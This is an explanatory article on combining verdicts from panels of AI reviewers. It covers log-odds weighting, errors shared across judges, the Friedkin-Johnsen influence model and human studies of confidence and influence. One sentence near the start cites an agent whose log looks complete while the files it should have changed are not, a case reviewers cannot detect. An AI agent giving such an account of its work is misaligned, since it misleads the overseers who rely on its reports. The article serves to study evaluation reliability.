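# Weighting AI reviewers by their confidence when their reliability is unknown

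## AI reviewers and the problem of weighting them

An AI reviewer, or AI judge, is a language model that gives a verdict or score on a piece of work, very often work that another language model produced. A panel consists of several reviewers judging the same item and a rule for combining their verdicts into one. The simplest rule gives every reviewer equal weight. If some reviewers are better than others, the panel's designer would like to give them more weight, but often can't tell which ones they are. One proposal is to give a verdict more weight the more confident the reviewer is in it.

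### Where panels work, and why correct answers are missing

An AI reviewer receives the work and supporting material, such as a list of criteria, and returns a score, a preference between two candidates or a written critique. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) attributes the use of AI reviewers to the limits of human graders and automatic metrics. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. Automatic metrics are cheap, but they compare an output with a fixed reference, which someone must be able to write in advance. A language model can judge an open-ended answer against written criteria quickly and repeatedly.

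Developers now use these verdicts to compare models, to filter synthetic text for training new ones, and to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. AI reviewers also check code patches and the conduct of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own). *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested AI judges on model outputs that included replies to adversarial prompts, and found the judges a viable alternative to human evaluators for basic quality and security checks. In healthcare, at least, evaluation is still the most common use. Of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 37 used the judge only to evaluate, nine made it part of a multi-agent system, and three used its scores as training rewards.

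In mathematics or programming, a grader can often check the final answer or run the code. AI reviewers tend to be used where such checks aren't possible. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software through its screen, describes AI reviewers as a source of reward for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) used three AI judges for two tasks with no single correct answer. Their agreement was moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 on one task and 0.47 on the other.

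In other cases there is a correct answer, but the reviewer cannot see it. You et al. give the example of an agent whose log looks complete while the files or database records it was supposed to change are in some other state. A reviewer that reads only the log cannot notice this. A more basic reason for the missing answers is that a designer who could easily get a complete answer key would hardly need the reviewers.

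### Competence on average and on one item

Competence, for present purposes, is how likely a reviewer is to be right. That phrase covers two quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes "general" competence, the chance of being right across all the cases that might come up, from "specific" competence, the chance of being right given the facts of a particular kind of case. The first is a weighted average of the second:

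P(right) = Σ P(right | x) · P(x),

where x runs over the kinds of case and P(x) is how often each kind occurs. Suppose 80% of the items are routine and a reviewer gets nine in ten of those right. The other 20% contain a plausible-looking mistake that usually fools it, and it gets only four in ten of those. Its average competence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Yet there is no item in the pile on which the reviewer has an 80% chance of being right.

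Actual AI reviewers show differences like these. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that no judge came first on all four of their datasets. Larger models were not always more accurate, either. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 beat the 1.7-billion version on one dataset (68% accuracy against 46%) but did slightly worse on another (77% against 78%).

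A fixed weight for each reviewer can at best reflect its average competence. To do better, the designer has to vary the weight from item to item, which requires a signal that also varies. A large part of the proposal's appeal is that a reviewer's confidence changes with each new item, while its record on past items does not.

### The benchmark case: known competence

We first consider what the right weights would be if each reviewer's competence were known. The oldest result here is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. It applies to a yes/no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand, and to voters who are each right with the same probability p, independently of one another. If p is above one half, a majority vote gets more accurate as voters join, and its accuracy approaches certainty. If p is below one half, its accuracy approaches zero. With five independent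 reviewers who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time.

Condorcet's voters are all equally good. For unequal ones, Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that the most accurate rule is a weighted majority vote in which each member's weight is proportional to the log-odds of being right:

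w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose reviewers vote on whether a piece of work is acceptable, and the odds start even. If a reviewer is right with probability p, on good and bad work alike, a vote of "acceptable" is p/(1 − p) times as likely when the work is acceptable as when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, that vote multiplies the odds in favour by p/(1 − p), and a vote the other way divides them by the same factor. If the reviewers err independently, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each vote then adds or subtracts its reviewer's weight, w = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the sign of the total shows which answer is more probable. When the starting odds are uneven, for instance because most submitted work is fine, the proof in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) adds ln(b/(1 − b)) to the total, where b is the share of acceptable work, and leaves the reviewers' weights unchanged.

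A reviewer at p = 0.5 gets weight zero because its vote is no more informative than a coin toss. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so the vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer. The weight depends only on the reviewer's own competence, so adding or removing other reviewers does not change it. The best member does not always decide the outcome under this rule. Shapley and Grofman consider a group with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. One of the best members alone is right 90% of the time and an equal vote is right 87.7% of the time, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because the two strong members decide when they agree and the majority of the three weak ones decides when they don't.

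Suppose a panel of six has one reviewer at p = 0.9 and five at p = 0.6. The strong reviewer has weight ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Each of the others has weight ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, for a combined 2.03. The strong reviewer therefore outvotes the other five combined, and the panel is right 90% of the time, as often as that reviewer alone. This weighting is justified because the strong reviewer still has a 54% chance of being right when all five others disagree. With equal votes and ties broken at random, the same panel would be right only about 77% of the time.

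### The cost of a wrong weight

All of this assumes that the 0.9 is correct. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025), which studies the same problem in academic peer review, calls exact knowledge of each reviewer's competence "highly unrealistic". The same seems true of AI reviewers when there is no answer key.

Suppose the designer believes the first reviewer is right 90% of the time, but it is actually right 60% of the time, like the other five. Under the designer's weights it still decides alone, so the panel is right 60% of the time. An equal vote among the six would be right about 68% of the time. An equal vote beats letting the first reviewer decide whenever that reviewer is right less than about 72% of the time.

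Errors in the weights do not always reduce accuracy this much. Abramowitz and colleagues work through a panel with competences 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, where the correct weights again make the best reviewer decide alone. They then let a chair who is right only 60% of the time set the weights, based on how often the chair and each reviewer would agree. The chair's weights are far too small and too close together, but the panel's accuracy is still 89.8%, compared with 90% for the correct weights and 82% for equal votes. Getting the reviewers in the right order and spotting any who are worse than chance seems to matter most. This is easier than knowing p, so a rough proxy may be enough. The six-reviewer panel went wrong because the designer got even the order wrong, rating one reviewer far above five others who were just as good.

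The benchmark's assumption that reviewers err independently is another weak point. Language models learn from overlapping data and often work from the same prompts, so they tend to make mistakes together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If the judges had erred independently at their individual rates, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, barely more than its best single member, and its nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Knowing each reviewer's accuracy does not solve this problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a three-reviewer case in which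 a rule that assumes independence uses the correct accuracy for every reviewer and still picks the wrong answer with near-certainty.

Shared errors also make equal votes less safe in the panel of six. Equal voting relies on errors cancelling out, which would not happen if the five weaker reviewers always erred together. The five would then be no more accurate than a single reviewer who is right 60% of the time, and since they outnumber the first reviewer, an equal vote would also be right 60% of the time, however good the first reviewer was.

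### Confidence in place of competence

In principle, the formula could use confidence directly. Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, proves that the log-odds result has an analogue in which members submit a degree of belief instead of a bare vote. The designer could then weight each verdict without an answer key, giving a reviewer a weight of 2.20 on an item where it was 90% sure and 0.41 on the next if it was only 60% sure. This works only if the reviewer's stated confidence matches its chance of being right.

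At least one training method already weights AI judges by their confidence. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, with two AI judges scoring its answers from 1 to 5. The method uses the probability each judge assigns to each score, and gives a judge less weight the more spread out those probabilities are (the weight is 1 divided by 1 plus their variance). Combined with a filter that discards answers on which the judges strongly disagree, this weighting produced a model that scored 0.364 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 0.339 for training with the better judge alone. Without the filter, the confidence weights gave 0.330, slightly worse than either judge alone.

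The result depended heavily on the choice of confidence measure. When Liu and colleagues kept the filter but used the probability of the judge's top score as its confidence, the result on a smaller test set fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the model's 0.266 before any training. Both measures are calculated from the same five probabilities, and both are natural ways to define confidence.

A different argument for the proposal is that group discussion already favours confident members when nobody assigns weights, so perhaps a designer should too. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) had language models discuss questions with one another. They found that a member's confidence relative to the others was the main factor in its influence, meaning the share of the group's final opinion that comes from that member's initial one. But this influence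 arises in discussion, whereas a designer chooses the weights and has to justify them. Bause and colleagues also make the benefit conditional on confidence tracking competence well enough.

The remaining questions are whether confidence can stand in for the unknown p, and whether the influence that confident members gain in real groups supports weighting reviewers by confidence. The second question requires a measure of influence, but a discussion provides only a series of shifting opinions. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, a sociological model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people in a group influence one another, can be used to calculate each member's share in the outcome from that series.

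## The Friedkin-Johnsen model of influence

The Friedkin-Johnsen model extends an older one in which the members of a group repeatedly average one another's opinions. The statistician Morris DeGroot gave the older model its general form in 1974. He wanted a simple procedure that would bring a group of experts, each with their own probabilities for the same outcomes, to a shared set of probabilities (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017, *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*). The designer of a panel of AI reviewers has a similar problem.

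### Repeated averaging

In DeGroot's procedure, every member divides a total weight of 1 among the members of the group, itself included. Its next opinion is the average of everyone's current opinions under those weights:

x_i(k+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(k).

Here x_j(k) is member j's opinion after k rounds, and w_ij is the weight that member i gives to member j. An opinion can be any number, such as a score or the probability that a piece of work is acceptable. For the whole group, the rule is x(k+1) = Wx(k), where W is a matrix (a table of numbers) in which each row holds one member's weights.

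The social psychologist John French had studied a special case in 1956. Suppose three people stand in a line, and each repeatedly updates their opinion to the equal-weight average of their own and their immediate neighbours' opinions. The three converge on a single opinion, and Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate that the middle person's initial opinion contributes 3/7 of it and each of the others' contributes 2/7. French called this share a person's social power.

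Agreement is the normal outcome. If every member keeps at least some weight on its own opinion, Proskurnikov and Tempo show, the group reaches consensus from any starting point exactly when at least one member can influence all the others, directly or through intermediaries. (Without self-weights the opinions may never settle. Two people who each adopt the other's opinion in full will swap opinions forever.)

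In DeGroot's model, a connected group always ends in agreement. Even two people who each give 99% of the weight to themselves and 1% to the other end in exact agreement, though more slowly. Friedkin (2015), in *The Problem of Social Control and Coordination of Complex Systems in Sociology*, calls this an important theoretical limitation, because sociologists want to explain disagreements that last.

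### A lasting pull toward the initial opinion

*Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) changed DeGroot's model only by having each member's initial opinion enter again in every round. In DeGroot's model, the initial opinions enter only at the start, and the averaging gradually blends them away. Friedkin and Johnsen argued that whatever led a person to an opinion, such as their interests or circumstances, keeps acting on them while they talk. An AI reviewer's training and instructions plausibly have a similar lasting effect.

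For language models, Bause and colleagues write the rule like this:

b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t).

The belief b_i(t) is what member i thinks after t rounds, and s_i is its initial belief. On a multiple-choice question a belief is a list of probabilities, one for each answer, and the rule applies to each probability separately. The three terms are as follows:

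- γ_i s_i is the pull of the initial belief. The stubbornness γ_i lies between 0 and 1, and a member with γ_i = 1 never moves.
- (1 − γ_i) α_i b_i(t) is the part of its current belief that the member carries over. The retention α_i also lies between 0 and 1.
- (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t) is the pull of the other members. The peer weights w_ij add up to 1, and a member gives itself no peer weight, since α_i already covers that.

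A member with γ = 0.5 and α = 0.4 gives 50% weight to its initial belief, 20% to its current belief and 30% to the average belief of its peers. If its initial belief was 0.9, its current belief is 0.7 and its peers average 0.3, its next belief is 0.45 + 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.68.

Stubbornness and retention are easy to confuse because both make a member slow to change. But given enough rounds, a member with high retention and no stubbornness can drift as far from its initial belief as the others take it. Stubbornness keeps pulling a member back toward its initial belief, with the same weight in every round.

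The form that Friedkin's own later work uses is more compact. Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, write

x(k+1) = AWx(k) + (I − A)x(0),

where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and A is a diagonal matrix that holds each member's openness to influence, a_ii. The 1990 paper had used a single openness value for the whole group. W is again DeGroot's matrix, with each member's weight on itself along its diagonal. The two forms describe the same process:

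| Share of a member's next opinion | Language-model form | Original form |
|---|---|---|
| Its own initial opinion | γ_i | 1 − a_ii |
| Its own current opinion | (1 − γ_i) α_i | a_ii w_ii |
| Member j's current opinion | (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) w_ij | a_ii w_ij |

Openness is 1 − γ. In the original W, the diagonal entries are the self-weights α, and the off-diagonal entries are the peer weights multiplied by 1 − α. Symbols vary between papers, so they are worth checking each time. For example, *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) writes stubbornness as θ, and Bause and colleagues use A for retention, not openness.

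### Settled opinions and influence

Opinions have settled when another round would change nothing. Call the settled opinions x*. Putting x* on both sides of the original form gives

x* = AWx* + (I − A)x(0),

and solving for x* gives

x* = Vx(0), with V = (I − AW)⁻¹(I − A).

Each settled opinion is a weighted average of the initial ones. To see why, expand V as a series:

V = (I − A) + AW(I − A) + (AW)²(I − A) + …

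The first term is the direct effect of each member's own initial opinion. The second covers initial opinions that reach a member through one step of listening, the third covers those that take two steps, and so on. The entries in every term are zero or positive, so V has no negative entries. If everybody starts with the same opinion, nobody ever moves, so each row of V must add up to 1. The entry v_ij is therefore the share of member i's settled opinion that comes from member j's initial opinion. Proskurnikov and Tempo prove that the process settles in this way, from any starting point, if every member either has some stubbornness or is influenced, directly or indirectly, by a member who does.

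Friedkin gives an example with two people. One has an openness of 0.4 and puts 25% of the weight on their own current opinion and 75% on the other's. The other has an openness of 0.6 and weights the two opinions equally. The less open person's settled opinion is 78% their own initial opinion and 22% the other's. The more open person's is 67% their own and 33% the other's. If the less open person starts at 0 and the other at 1, they end at 0.22 and 0.67. DeGroot's rule with the same W would bring both to 0.6.

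A member's influence π is its average share across the whole group:

π_j = (1/n) Σ_i v_ij,

where n is the number of members. The influences add up to 1, and the average of the settled opinions equals Σ_j π_j x_j(0). Influence thus works like a set of weights on the initial opinions. (If the group's answer is something other than the plain average of the settled opinions, for instance one member's final opinion, then π has to use the same rule.) Friedkin and colleagues call this quantity influence centrality. Google's original PageRank is the same calculation applied to web pages, with hyperlinks as the weights and a γ of 0.15 for every page.

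In Friedkin's pair, the less open person has an influence of 0.56 and the other has 0.44. Under DeGroot's rule, with the same listening weights, their influences would be 0.40 and 0.60. The lasting pull of initial opinions reverses which of the two has more influence.

Exact consensus is now the exception. If the group agrees on some opinion and stays there, any member with even a little stubbornness must have started at that opinion, or its initial opinion would still be pulling it away. Friedkin concludes that a group can reach consensus from every possible starting point only if at most one member has any stubbornness. If exactly one does, and it can reach all the others, everybody ends up at its initial opinion, so its influence is 1 whether its γ is 0.9 or 0.01. A member's influence therefore depends on how stubborn it is compared with the rest of the group.

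Discussion can even create disagreement. *Social positions in influence networks* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1997) describes eight people in two groups of four, with one person in each group linked to the other group. The two linked people both start at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the leaders of their groups start at 0 and 100. With an openness of 0.75 for everyone, the linked people end at 32.5 and 67.5. All eight end up close to 50 only as openness approaches 1.

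Since every settled opinion is an average of the initial opinions, none can lie outside their range. Friedkin and Johnsen wanted this property because experiments had found it in human groups. It doesn't always hold for language models. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) observed discussions in which the probability of the correct answer rose above every member's initial value.

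### The coupling assumption

In the original form, a member's openness and its self-weight are separate numbers. Friedkin often ties them together by assuming that

a_ii = 1 − w_ii.

In the language-model notation, this means γ_i = α_i. A member with a self-weight of one ignores the others and keeps its initial opinion. If its self-weight is zero, it is completely open to the others and its initial opinion has no lasting influence. For values in between, the self-weight sets both the weight on the member's initial opinion and how the remaining weight is split between its current opinion and the other members' opinions. With a self-weight of 0.5, a member forms its next opinion from 50% initial opinion, 25% current opinion and 25% the other members' opinions.

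The assumption is convenient because each member needs only one number instead of two. Proskurnikov and Tempo explain the rationale that a person's initial opinion reflects the group's history up to that point, so their self-confidence should also determine how firmly they hold on to that opinion. They drop the assumption in their own treatment because a lasting influence might have other sources, such as the media, and needn't pull toward the initial opinion. Bause and colleagues also keep γ and α separate, and the values in Friedkin's two-person example don't satisfy the assumption either.

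This matters for any argument that infers confidence from influence. If we read self-weight as self-confidence, the coupled model makes confident members stubborn by definition, so a researcher who used it could not report the link between confidence and stubbornness as a discovery. With γ and α separate, researchers can use data to test whether confident members are more stubborn.

### Three reviewers

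Suppose three AI reviewers discuss whether a piece of code is correct, and it is. Reviewer 1 has a stubbornness of 0.8, and reviewers 2 and 3 have 0.2 each. There is no retention (α = 0), and each reviewer gives its two peers equal weight. Reviewer 1 initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to the correct verdict, and the other two each assign it 0.8.

Reviewers 2 and 3 start at the same point and follow the same rule, so they always agree with each other. Write p for reviewer 1's settled belief and q for theirs. Then

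p = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2q
q = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (p + q)/2,

which gives p = 0.15 and q = 0.37. The beliefs develop as follows:

| Round | Reviewer 1 | Reviewers 2 and 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Settled | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Before the discussion, a majority vote and the plain average both give the correct verdict. After two rounds, all three reviewers would vote for the wrong one.

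Reviewer 1's initial belief makes up 92% of its own settled belief and 62% of each of the others', so its influence is (0.923 + 0.615 + 0.615)/3 = 0.718. The other two have 0.141 each. The settled average is therefore 0.718 × 0.1 + 0.282 × 0.8 = 0.30.

All the peer weights are equal, so reviewers 2 and 3 give reviewer 1 no more weight than they give each other. Reviewer 1 gains its influence by barely changing its number while they change theirs, so they receive nearly the same low number from it in every round. If all three were equally stubborn, at 0.8 or at 0.2, each would have an influence of one third and the average would stay at 0.57. The missing retention makes little difference here. Under the coupling assumption, which sets each reviewer's α equal to its γ, reviewer 1's influence would be 0.73 and the settled average would be 0.29.

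### Truth and the source of the weights

The code in the example is correct, but the calculation doesn't use that fact. If reviewer 1 had started at 0.9 and the others at 0.2, the influences would be the same, and the discussion would have raised the average from 0.43 to 0.70, correcting the majority's error.

Proskurnikov and Tempo interpret the update rule in another way that supports the same point. Each member acts as if it were minimising a quantity with two parts, its distance from the other members' current opinions and its distance from its own starting point. Its distance from the truth is not included. As Friedkin puts it, the initial opinions, A and W determine every outcome. A reviewer's competence can therefore affect the result only through those inputs, for example if competent reviewers are more stubborn or if the others give them more weight.

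The model can't settle whether they do, because it takes the weights as given. Friedkin and Johnsen left the content of the weights to theory or empirical work. In practice, a researcher can record the opinions in each round, find the values of γ, α and w that best reproduce them, and calculate π from those values, which measures influence but doesn't explain it. Friedkin shows that if W is known, a member's openness can be calculated from the opinions alone. It is the distance the member moved, divided by the distance between its initial opinion and the weighted average of the settled opinions it listens to. Reviewer 2 moved 0.43 out of a possible 0.54, which gives its openness of 0.8. A high fitted γ therefore means only that a member moved little in response to what it heard. It would be the same whether the member had better evidence or an instruction to hold its ground.

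Even a change in the weights has to come from outside the model. In *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks*, Jia, MirTabatabaei and colleagues (2015) had to supplement DeGroot's averaging with a separate mechanism based on research into how people come to see themselves, so that people's self-weights could shift from one issue to the next.

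## Where influence comes from in human groups

Friedkin and Johnsen left it to later work to explain why some members of a group get more weight than others. Friedkin's own explanation is reflected appraisal, the idea that people judge themselves partly by how others respond to them. The concept goes back to the sociologist Charles Cooley in 1902. On a committee that meets every month, for example, a member who swayed the last decision comes to the next meeting surer of their views and harder to persuade, while a member who convinced no one comes readier to give way.

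### Reflected appraisal

Friedkin and colleagues put this into one equation:

w_ii(s+1) = π_i(s).

A member's self-weight on issue s + 1 equals their influence on issue s or, in a second version, their average influence over all earlier issues. Friedkin and colleagues also make the coupling assumption, so a member's stubbornness equals their self-weight.

Under this rule, an early advantage grows. Suppose three people each start with a self-weight of one third. The first person gives the other two equal weight, but they each give the first person four times as much weight as they give each other. The first person's influence on the first issue is 0.41. That becomes their self-weight on the second issue, where their influence rises to 0.53. Over the next three issues, their influence rises to 0.68, 0.83 and 0.92.

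In simulations by Friedkin and colleagues, if every member of a group can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, one person nearly always becomes completely closed to influence while the rest become completely open. The group then agrees on that person's initial opinion, "whatever it may be". A group of perfect peers, who all give each other equal weight, is an exception. A sharp change in who listens to whom can also put a different person in charge.

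Accuracy plays no part in the calculation. The first person's early advantage might come from knowledge, seniority or a loud voice, and the rule would build on it in the same way. This dominance tends to make the group's average opinion less accurate even when the dominant person is as accurate as everyone else. If the members' initial errors are independent and have the same variance σ², the variance of the average opinion after discussion is σ² Σ π_j². Bullo, Fagnani and Franci (2019), in *Finite-Time Influence Systems and the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, use this relationship to show that a crowd stays accurate as it grows only if no single member's influence remains sizeable. In the group of three, equal influence gives a variance of 0.33σ². By the fifth issue it is 0.85σ², about two and a half times as much. The first person's dominance would make the average more accurate than equal influence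 does only if their error variance were less than about 30% of each of the others'.

Friedkin and colleagues looked for the mechanism in 30 groups of four undergraduates. Each group discussed 15 choice dilemmas, which ask how sure of success a person should be before giving up a safe option for a riskier one with a higher payoff. Members privately recorded their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked until their opinions settled. Afterwards, each member divided 100 points among all four members, including themselves, to show how much each had influenced their final opinion. With these points as weights, the Friedkin-Johnsen model's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the members' final opinions.

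Members who had been more influential on earlier issues reported higher self-weights on the next one, and this relationship grew stronger over the sequence. By the end, a member whose average past influence was 0.1 higher gave themselves about 17 more of the 100 points. More members also gave themselves all 100. The discussions got shorter, from about 15 minutes to about 11, but the groups did not agree more often. Of the 450 discussions, 37% ended in disagreement.

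These results fit reflected appraisal, but stubbornness could also explain them. Someone who is stubborn by temperament would tend to have high influence on one issue and a high self-weight on the next, however others reacted. An average over many issues would measure such a trait better than an average over two or three, and this could also make the relationship grow. Friedkin and colleagues limit their claim to groups whose members want to agree and see a failure to agree as a problem. Since choice dilemmas have no correct answers, the experiment could not show whether the influential members deserved their influence.

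### Groups that learn the right answers

Askarisichani, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks*, gave 31 teams of four the same 45 multiple-choice trivia questions, each with a correct answer. Each member answered alone and then saw the others' answers. The team discussed the question by text chat, submitted a joint answer, and immediately saw the correct one. After every five questions, the members divided 100 chips among themselves to show how much each person had influenced their answers.

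After 45 rounds in which everyone could see who had been right, members who had answered more questions correctly on their own received more chips from their teammates (r = 0.35), but expertise accounted for only about 12% of the variation in influence. One team, whose members had individual scores of 70%, 58%, 49% and 36%, did identify its strongest member early on.

Askarisichani and colleagues also wanted to test the confidence heuristic, the tendency to treat a confident manner as a sign of good information. They cite an earlier study in which expressed confidence was the only significant behavioural difference between persuaders and the people they persuaded. In their own data, members with more "confidence" received more chips from their teammates, but the correlation was weaker (r = 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation).

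However, "confidence" here means the number of chips a member kept for themselves, which is the self-weight in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. It is a weak measure of how sure the person was of any particular answer, since they might keep 60 chips because they felt certain, had ignored the chat, or had seen themselves outscore the others. Accuracy and self-weight both predicted influence when included in the same regression. Ten percentage points more accuracy was associated with 1.7 more chips from each teammate, and keeping ten more chips was associated with 1.1 more.

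Less accurate members, who had the most to gain from following an expert, seem to have been worse at recognising one. The less accurate a member was, the closer they came to giving everyone 25 chips. However, this measures only how unevenly a member divided the chips, not whether the extra chips went to the right person.

The feedback matters for interpreting these results because it made competence partly visible, so teammates had something better than confidence to go on. Askarisichani and colleagues suggest that people might rely more on confidence when they get no feedback or when a question has no right answer, but they did not test this. They tested a version of reflected appraisal, and it predicted the next division of chips no better than assuming no change. In that version, self-weight rises when a member outperforms the team, not when they have influenced it, so the test doesn't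 count directly against Friedkin's rule.

### When a correct answer spreads

A group member who has the right answer can sometimes demonstrate it. Friedkin and Bullo (2017), in *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences*, studied questions that have a correct answer and a method for finding it that one person can explain to another. Earlier experiments had given mixed results on when groups agree on the truth and when they abandon it. Friedkin and Bullo argue that the Friedkin-Johnsen model substantially clarifies when each happens.

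In that model, if one member never changes their opinion and the others are open to influence, the whole group ends up with that member's initial opinion, whether it is right or wrong. The group therefore reaches the correct answer when the people who know it are also the ones who hold firm.

Friedkin thinks people who know a topic well are unlikely to change their minds, according to *The Dynamics of Opinion* (Medina, 2017), an article from his and Bullo's university. But he adds that a person "can be highly charismatic, but ignorant," and that people who don't know the topic can be swayed by someone who merely seems authoritative.

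Being able to argue also helps. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the counterintuitive correct answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it. When they could only show each other their answers, it spread little or not at all. (A discussion also reveals how sure people are, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the arguments.)

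### Following the more confident of two

When nobody can demonstrate the answer, confidence may be the most useful thing people can share. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) tested this with a visual task. Two people watched a pair of very brief displays, and each decided which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. If they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer.

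Bahrami and colleagues measured each person's sensitivity s, which is higher the more sharply the person's choices respond to small differences in contrast. They then calculated how sensitive the pair should be, depending on what its members manage to share:

| What the pair can use | Sensitivity of the pair |
|---|---|
| Only their choices, with a coin toss to settle disagreements | (s₁ + s₂)/2 |
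| Their choices, plus feedback on who is usually right | the higher of s₁ and s₂ |
| Their choices and their confidence each time | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 |
| Everything each of them saw, and how reliable it was | √(s₁² + s₂²) |

In the third row, a person's confidence reflects how strong their impression was compared with the noise in their own perception, and the pair goes with whoever is more confident. Two people with sensitivities of 1 and 0.8 would together reach 1.27, better than either alone. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, they would reach only 0.92, worse than the better one alone. The pair does better than its stronger member only when the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger one's.

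This loss occurs even when nobody exaggerates, since the formula assumes that both people report their confidence accurately. A poor observer will sometimes mistake noise for a strong impression, and the pair then follows the wrong person. The fourth row avoids this problem because it accounts for each person's reliability.

The experimental results matched the third row. Fifteen pairs of similar ability did better together than their better member did alone. The researchers then secretly added noise to one or both members' displays in some rounds. Pairs still gained when both members had the same amount of noise, but not when only one had it. Most pairs whose sensitivities differed by more than the break-even ratio did worse than their better member.

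Two further experiments separated the effect of sharing confidence from that of feedback. In one, pairs learned the correct answer each time but could exchange only their choices, and they gained nothing. In the other, pairs could talk and did gain, although they never found out whether they had been right. This second result is the most encouraging in the human literature for using confidence in place of known competence. A later study, *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (2019), found that pairs of similar ability who communicated through touch gained about as much as pairs who talked, and did so five times faster. The confidence-sharing model also explained the choices of the pairs who used touch.

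Choosing the more confident of two people's answers can improve accuracy even if the two never meet. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had 38 people do the same visual task alone and rate their confidence in every answer. He then paired people of similar accuracy and took the more confident person's answer each time. This gave 69.9% correct answers, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Taking the most confident of three people's answers raised accuracy to 71.9%. The rule also beat the better member on questions about which of two European countries was larger or had more people.

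### Questions that mislead most people

Koriat suspected that the rule had worked because most people get most questions right. He therefore tried it on comparisons of lines and shapes that included many items on which the majority was wrong. These are the percentages of correct answers across the two tasks:

| | Better member | Weaker member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
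| Items most people got right | 82.5 | 82.6 | 85.9 | 79.2 |
| Items most people got wrong | 26.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 31.9 |

On the misleading items, the less confident person was the better guide. Following the more confident person was worse than always following either member of the pair, even the one who was less accurate across all the items. General-knowledge questions produced the same reversal. Koriat's earlier results suggest that the more confident person is probably right when two people disagree about whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, but probably wrong when they disagree about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia.

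Koriat's explanation is that confidence follows how popular an answer is, and popular answers are usually correct. Earlier, in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), he had found that confidence and accuracy were positively correlated on questions where the majority was right and negatively correlated where it was wrong. In his model, different people draw on much the same pool of considerations. Each person answers using the few that come to mind, and feels surer the more of these agree.

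Suppose 70% of the considerations in the pool favour answer A, and everyone draws five at random and goes with the majority. About 84% of people will choose A, with an average of 3.8 of their five considerations supporting it. The other 16% will choose B, with an average of 3.2 supporting it. The people who choose A will be more numerous and, on average, more confident, whether or not A is true. Their confidence accurately reflects the considerations they drew, but the pool itself may be misleading.

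A question can be hard without being misleading in this way. Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016), in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, distinguished hard questions from misleading ones by letting people answer "I am not sure". Fifty-two students answered each of five questions ten times. After each round, they saw how many of the people they were connected to had chosen each answer. A correct answer earned 10 tokens, "I am not sure" earned 6 and a wrong answer earned nothing, so a definite answer was worth giving only if a student was at least 60% sure of it. Girard and colleagues call a question tricky to the extent that people gave a definite wrong answer in the first round.

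On two of the questions, 25% of the students answered correctly at the start. One was a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, and 46% confidently got it wrong. After ten rounds, only 27% had it right. The other asked whether a picture contained more black or white dots, and most students said they weren't sure. Only 16% gave a definite wrong answer, and after ten rounds 82% were right. Unusually, the researchers had told everyone that somebody in the group knew the answer to the dots question, so the unsure students had good reason to trust anyone who gave a definite answer.

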